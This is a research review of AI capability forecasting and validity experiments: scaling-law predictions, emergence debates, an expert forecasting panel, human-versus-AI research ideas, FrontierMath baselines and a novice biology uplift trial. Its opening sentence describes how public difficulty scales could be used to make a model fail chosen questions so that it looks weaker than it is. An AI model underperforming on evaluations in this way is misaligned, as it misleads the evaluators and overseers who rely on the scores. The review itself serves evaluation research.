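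A developer who wanted a model to look weaker than it was could also use the public scales to choose which questions the model should fail, and so produce a believable pattern of errors.

Neither paper mentions Open Philanthropy's data science grant to Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke. PredictaBoard, which Cheke did not co-write, lists Open Philanthropy among Pacchiardi's funders. The paper on general scales, which all three co-wrote, acknowledges a scholarship funded by Open Philanthropy, along with support from Microsoft and from Spanish and European public bodies. Open Philanthropy supported some of the people involved, but there is no evidence that it commissioned either project. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales from the general scales paper to select smaller test sets. *Nature* published the general scales paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation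 Models Research*.

### The scores of future models

An assessor cannot make predictions about a model that does not exist yet, because it needs a record of the model's past answers. Researchers usually predict a future model's score with a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the computing power used in training. But each family of models converts computing power into performance at its own rate, and most families have only three to five sizes to fit a curve to. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also explains that, in the standard method, a formula fitted to one model and benchmark does not apply to others.

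In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled data on 77 public models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

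The method then has two steps. Within a family, each component S rises with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where θ and ν differ between families. If one family gains two units of ability from a tenfold increase in compute and another gains one, the second needs a hundredfold increase to gain two. The next step uses a logistic curve to turn the three components into a score on the benchmark of interest, and this curve is the same for all families.

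Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from much weaker models, and programming ability was an important predictor on both. However, they held out only the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

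The same approach predicted how much two elicitation techniques, asking the model to reason step by step and combining five such answers, would help on school mathematics problems. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew faster as models improved. Predictions like these would help evaluators judge how far a low score might rise with more effort.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions held up well on the tasks they highlighted, which is better evidence than a fit to old data. The method needs a new model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on a harder one, so it can save an evaluator an expensive test once a model exists. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained also requires guessing how much compute it will use and how efficiently.

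The 2025 call only cited this paper, and Hashimoto's grant for work on AI-generated ideas is no reason to count it as funded research.

Zhou and colleagues object that such components depend on which models and benchmarks go into the analysis. For example, one earlier study found three factors behind language models' scores, while another found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation. If new models change the components, forecasters have to redo the formulas just when they most need them. Ability scores from the demand scales avoid this problem because they use only one model's results, but they do not predict how the next model will perform.

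### Later tests of scaling laws

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the benchmark score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of compute should fall below. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, fitting the estimates to models from one period and checking what share of models from the next period scored below them. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%.

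Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, newer models beat the old ceiling more often than expected, and the ceiling for a given amount of training compute kept rising. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on a separate 2025 mathematics contest. Better training after the initial phase, including training models to reason, is a likely cause of the rise, but the study does not separate it from other improvements. The ceiling for following instructions also rose, but less.

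The four stable results are less impressive than they sound. Most of the periods lasted only three months, and the researchers compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so they did not test predictions for larger models. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, while the curve missed it by 2.2. The study also used compute directly instead of the three components that Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test on newer models. It left out the computing power that a model uses while answering, which matters a great deal for reasoning models.

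Other researchers have tried to loosen the assumptions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for more differences between model families. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. On some tasks accuracy levelled off as models grew, and on others it fell, which no steadily rising curve can reproduce.

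### Whether abilities appear suddenly

All these methods assume that performance changes gradually enough to extrapolate. If a dangerous ability appeared all at once, tests on smaller models would give no warning. Open Philanthropy cited papers on both sides of the debate over whether abilities emerge this way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* identified tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* replied that the jump comes from the scoring rule.

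A scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. If the grader requires every digit to be right, the model passes with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Someone who saw only the pass rate would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic. Partial credit for each correct digit would remove the jump.

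But an answer with four of its five digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer, so the jump in the pass rate is real for that person even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A smooth measure chosen after the jump also doesn't help a forecaster, who has to find one beforehand.

Ruan and colleagues favoured another explanation, that earlier studies had too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Using many more models, they examined four tasks from the original list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. To avoid making the arithmetic predictions too easy, they removed a related mathematics benchmark from the inputs and allowed only very small models. They could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict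 where performance would rise sharply. Predictions based on compute alone were much less accurate.

So some apparently sudden abilities were predictable without changing the scoring rule. But a forecaster still needs a few models that have begun to succeed at the task, and these results don't rule out a real jump on another task, especially one that depends on a new training method.

### The expert panel

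Statistical methods are of little use for predicting capabilities that no benchmark measures, or when advances in capabilities will change the world. Open Philanthropy therefore funded a panel of experts through its companion call of 2023. *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists $1,071,000 for the panel over two years and does not name the call, but the description matches. The result was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) thank Open Philanthropy and another donor, Craig Falls, for funding. Their co-authors include Narayanan and Hashimoto, whose groups received benchmark grants.

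The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year survey. Its participants are more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's launch post. The questions have verifiable answers. Examples in Wladawsky-Berger (2025) include when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips and what the best benchmark scores will be in 2027 and 2030.

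The experts predicted large effects on work, science and electricity use by 2040 but disagreed widely about their size and timing. Leaders of AI companies expected much faster change than the experts or the public did.

In surveys of this kind, the wording of a question can sway the answers, and the people who agree to take part may be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking the same people repeatedly could help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists for the first time revisited a question from the opening survey of summer 2025.

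One of LEAP's best-known early results was wrong as first reported. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But a reader pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous forum user titotal added that respondents had probably misread the long question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and including separate questions that the institute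 could score later.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the forecasts that can now be checked were too low. In the fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on that survey, gives as its first finding that benchmark scores had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations.

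Todd (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were too low.

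These misses are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts for many benchmarks will all be too low at once, so a long list of errors may have a single cause. The record on benchmark scores is also not a good guide to the panel's forecasts for 2040, which are mostly about work, energy and science.

Better forecasts of capability might not settle the larger arguments about AI. In another study funded by Open Philanthropy, Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked experts about AI's economic effects and examined why their answers differed. Most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were divided in a similar way.

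### Where prediction fails

Predictions about a given model and task have the best support, because researchers have checked them against thousands of recorded answers, including answers on benchmarks that were new to the assessors. Predictions of future scores have been accurate over a few months and for some kinds of task. Expert forecasts of when capabilities will appear have the weakest record. They have mostly erred by underestimating progress, which matters for safety because it leaves less time to prepare.

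The statistical methods are least accurate when developers change how they build models. Reasoning models were the hardest to predict on unfamiliar benchmarks, and mathematics scores exceeded the old ceilings. Dangerous-capability tests often combine a new kind of model with an unfamiliar task. On present evidence, a high predicted score is a good reason to run an expensive test early, but skipping the test because the predicted score is low is not safe.

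## Experiments that compare test scores with people's work

Forecasting a benchmark score is useful only if the score means something outside the benchmark. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests on which high scores go with high real-world performance and low scores with poor performance. To show that a test meets this standard, researchers need people to attempt the same tasks, which gives a human baseline, or to try using the AI's output in real work. Repairing a grader or improving a scaling law can't show this.

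### Research ideas judged on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared experts' research ideas with a language model's. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing and asked each for one idea about prompting language models, on a topic such as coding, factuality or social bias. The participants had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. The team matched each human idea with one on the same topic from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent read related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand.

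Seventy-nine experts, 24 of whom had also written ideas, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. A language model had rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones. Across 298 reviews, AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

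Reviews of the same idea or by the same reviewer are not independent, so Si and colleagues tested the novelty result in three ways. They counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, and compared the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas. AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests, but their lead in excitement was not significant when the reviews of each idea were averaged.

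The human baseline was not especially demanding, because the agent was compared with researchers' middling ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed theirs at about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed often. When one half of the reviewers picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to a major AI conference. Language models could not replace the reviewers, since the best AI judge agreed with them only 53.3% of the time.

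Scoring ideas one at a time also misses repetition. Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the overall distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers.

### The same ideas carried out

A research idea can look better as a proposal than it does once someone has carried it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics but not their ideas, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written the ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the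 papers and code. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

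The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower as finished projects on all four measures, and their scores fell significantly more on each. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05, which turned a 1.17-point lead for the AI ideas into a 0.66-point deficit. When each idea counts once, the lead was statistically significant but the deficit was not. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human ideas significantly better on everything in the table except novelty, but this overstates the certainty because four or five reviewers read each paper. The experiment is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

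Luck may explain some of the fall. When reviewers agree so little, an idea with a high score probably got generous reviewers, and new reviewers will tend to score it lower. The 24 AI ideas had averaged about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than all the AI ideas in the first study, which could account for roughly half a point of the 1.88-point fall.

The reviewers' comments suggest a larger cause, which is that reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers also used automatic grading instead of the planned study with human judges. For one of these, a reviewer had praised the plan to involve native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised their absence. Leaving out all six projects did not change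 the conclusions.

This is a failure of construct validity. The proposal scores measured how promising an idea sounded, which was on average a fair guide to how well human ideas would turn out, but not AI ideas. This bias is worse than noise because adding reviewers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The studies covered only prompting methods, which are easy to try, so the size of the bias may differ in other fields.

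Both papers acknowledge gifts from Open Philanthropy and funding from Amazon, American government agencies and others. Neither mentions the Stanford grant, but Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for it closely matches these experiments, so it very probably helped pay for them. Although the project is called a benchmark in the grant's title, it produced some of the most direct evidence on validity of any work Open Philanthropy supported.

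### How well people do on FrontierMath

Open Philanthropy also paid for a human baseline on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* lists $70,000 in March 2025 for a tournament and further testing of models, and Epoch AI thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting the tournament. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists competed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

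According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of people solved an average of 19% of 23 problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, a lead of less than one problem. No team solved more than 26%. But the teams' combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%, well above o4-mini's score.

The average score is probably too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and the combined score is probably too high because it gives people eight attempts and the model one. If eight teams each had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that a fair figure for the competition would be between 20% and 30%.

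Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. When Epoch AI tested the adjustment on o4-mini, it predicted a score of about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model had actually scored 19%. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their level, in which case the adjusted human scores are also too high. However, people might have scored much higher with a longer time limit. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

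Digital Applied (2026) reports that an Epoch AI audit found errors in 42% of the original problems and that a corrected version came out in June 2026. Some of the 23 competition problems may have had errors.

OpenAI's access to the problems raised a separate doubt about the models' scores. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI was involved, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes. Epoch AI replied in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set hidden. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

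The hidden set later allowed a partial check of whether OpenAI's access had inflated scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no sign that access inflated this model's scores, but they don't show whether it inflated those of o3, the model the dispute was originally about.

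In September 2026, OpenAI described Tier 4 as saturated and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98%. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had announced a successor of 68 open problems, listed in its *AI in math*. A success on one of these problems needs no human baseline, since no mathematician had solved it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A human baseline doesn't show whether people can do more with a model's help. In early 2025, o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That score would be a warning if the model's knowledge could make a beginner skilled in the laboratory. The 2025 call invited plans for randomised trials with novices, among other work.

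Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group with internet access alone and a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instruction. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scientists assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

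*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

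Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely.

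Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. So novices can get useful answers from these models, at least when the task only requires an answer. In the laboratory study, novices also had to keep cells alive and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups in that study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that a beginner might not notice, such as giving wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. It is hard to say how much each of these problems mattered, and the two studies differed in tasks and participants.

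Another possible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, which might have helped a model spot what was wrong. But people who used the models more, or sent more pictures, did no better at cell culture.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded the trial along with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The paper does not name Open Philanthropy, but the 2025 call thanks Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, as an Open Philanthropy colleague. Open Philanthropy paid for LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills and one of the benchmarks whose practical meaning the trial cast doubt on. The grant came out of the 2023 call and is listed in Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse benchmarks for biology research and development*.

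A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts reach dangerous capabilities first. That objection does limit what the trial can show about catastrophe, but it matters less for benchmark validity, since developers had been using benchmark results to judge the risk from novices too. METR agrees that trials with experts are necessary but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

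### The price of a direct check

These experiments are the most direct test of whether a score carries over to real work, and their results can change people's views. Forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the biology trial's result and one another's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Because they saw both at once, the change can't be attributed to the trial alone.

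But studying people is slow and expensive. At the rates given in the Stanford papers, participants earned about $27,000 for writing and reviewing proposals and about $123,000 for carrying out and reviewing 43 of them. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. METR notes that this is less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, and considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model is much cheaper, however, and remains useful until models score near the maximum.

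The results also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a year old when Si and colleagues reported how its ideas had turned out. During the biology trial, companies released four new frontier models, and participants received two of them partway through, so the treatment changed. When the trial was published in February 2026, the models it described were from the previous summer.

METR's plan is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. A single trial can show that a high score did not bring a large benefit in one case, but it would take several trials with different models to learn whether rising scores predict that people can do more. The plan also depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them if a trial six months later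 shows that tighter safeguards are needed.
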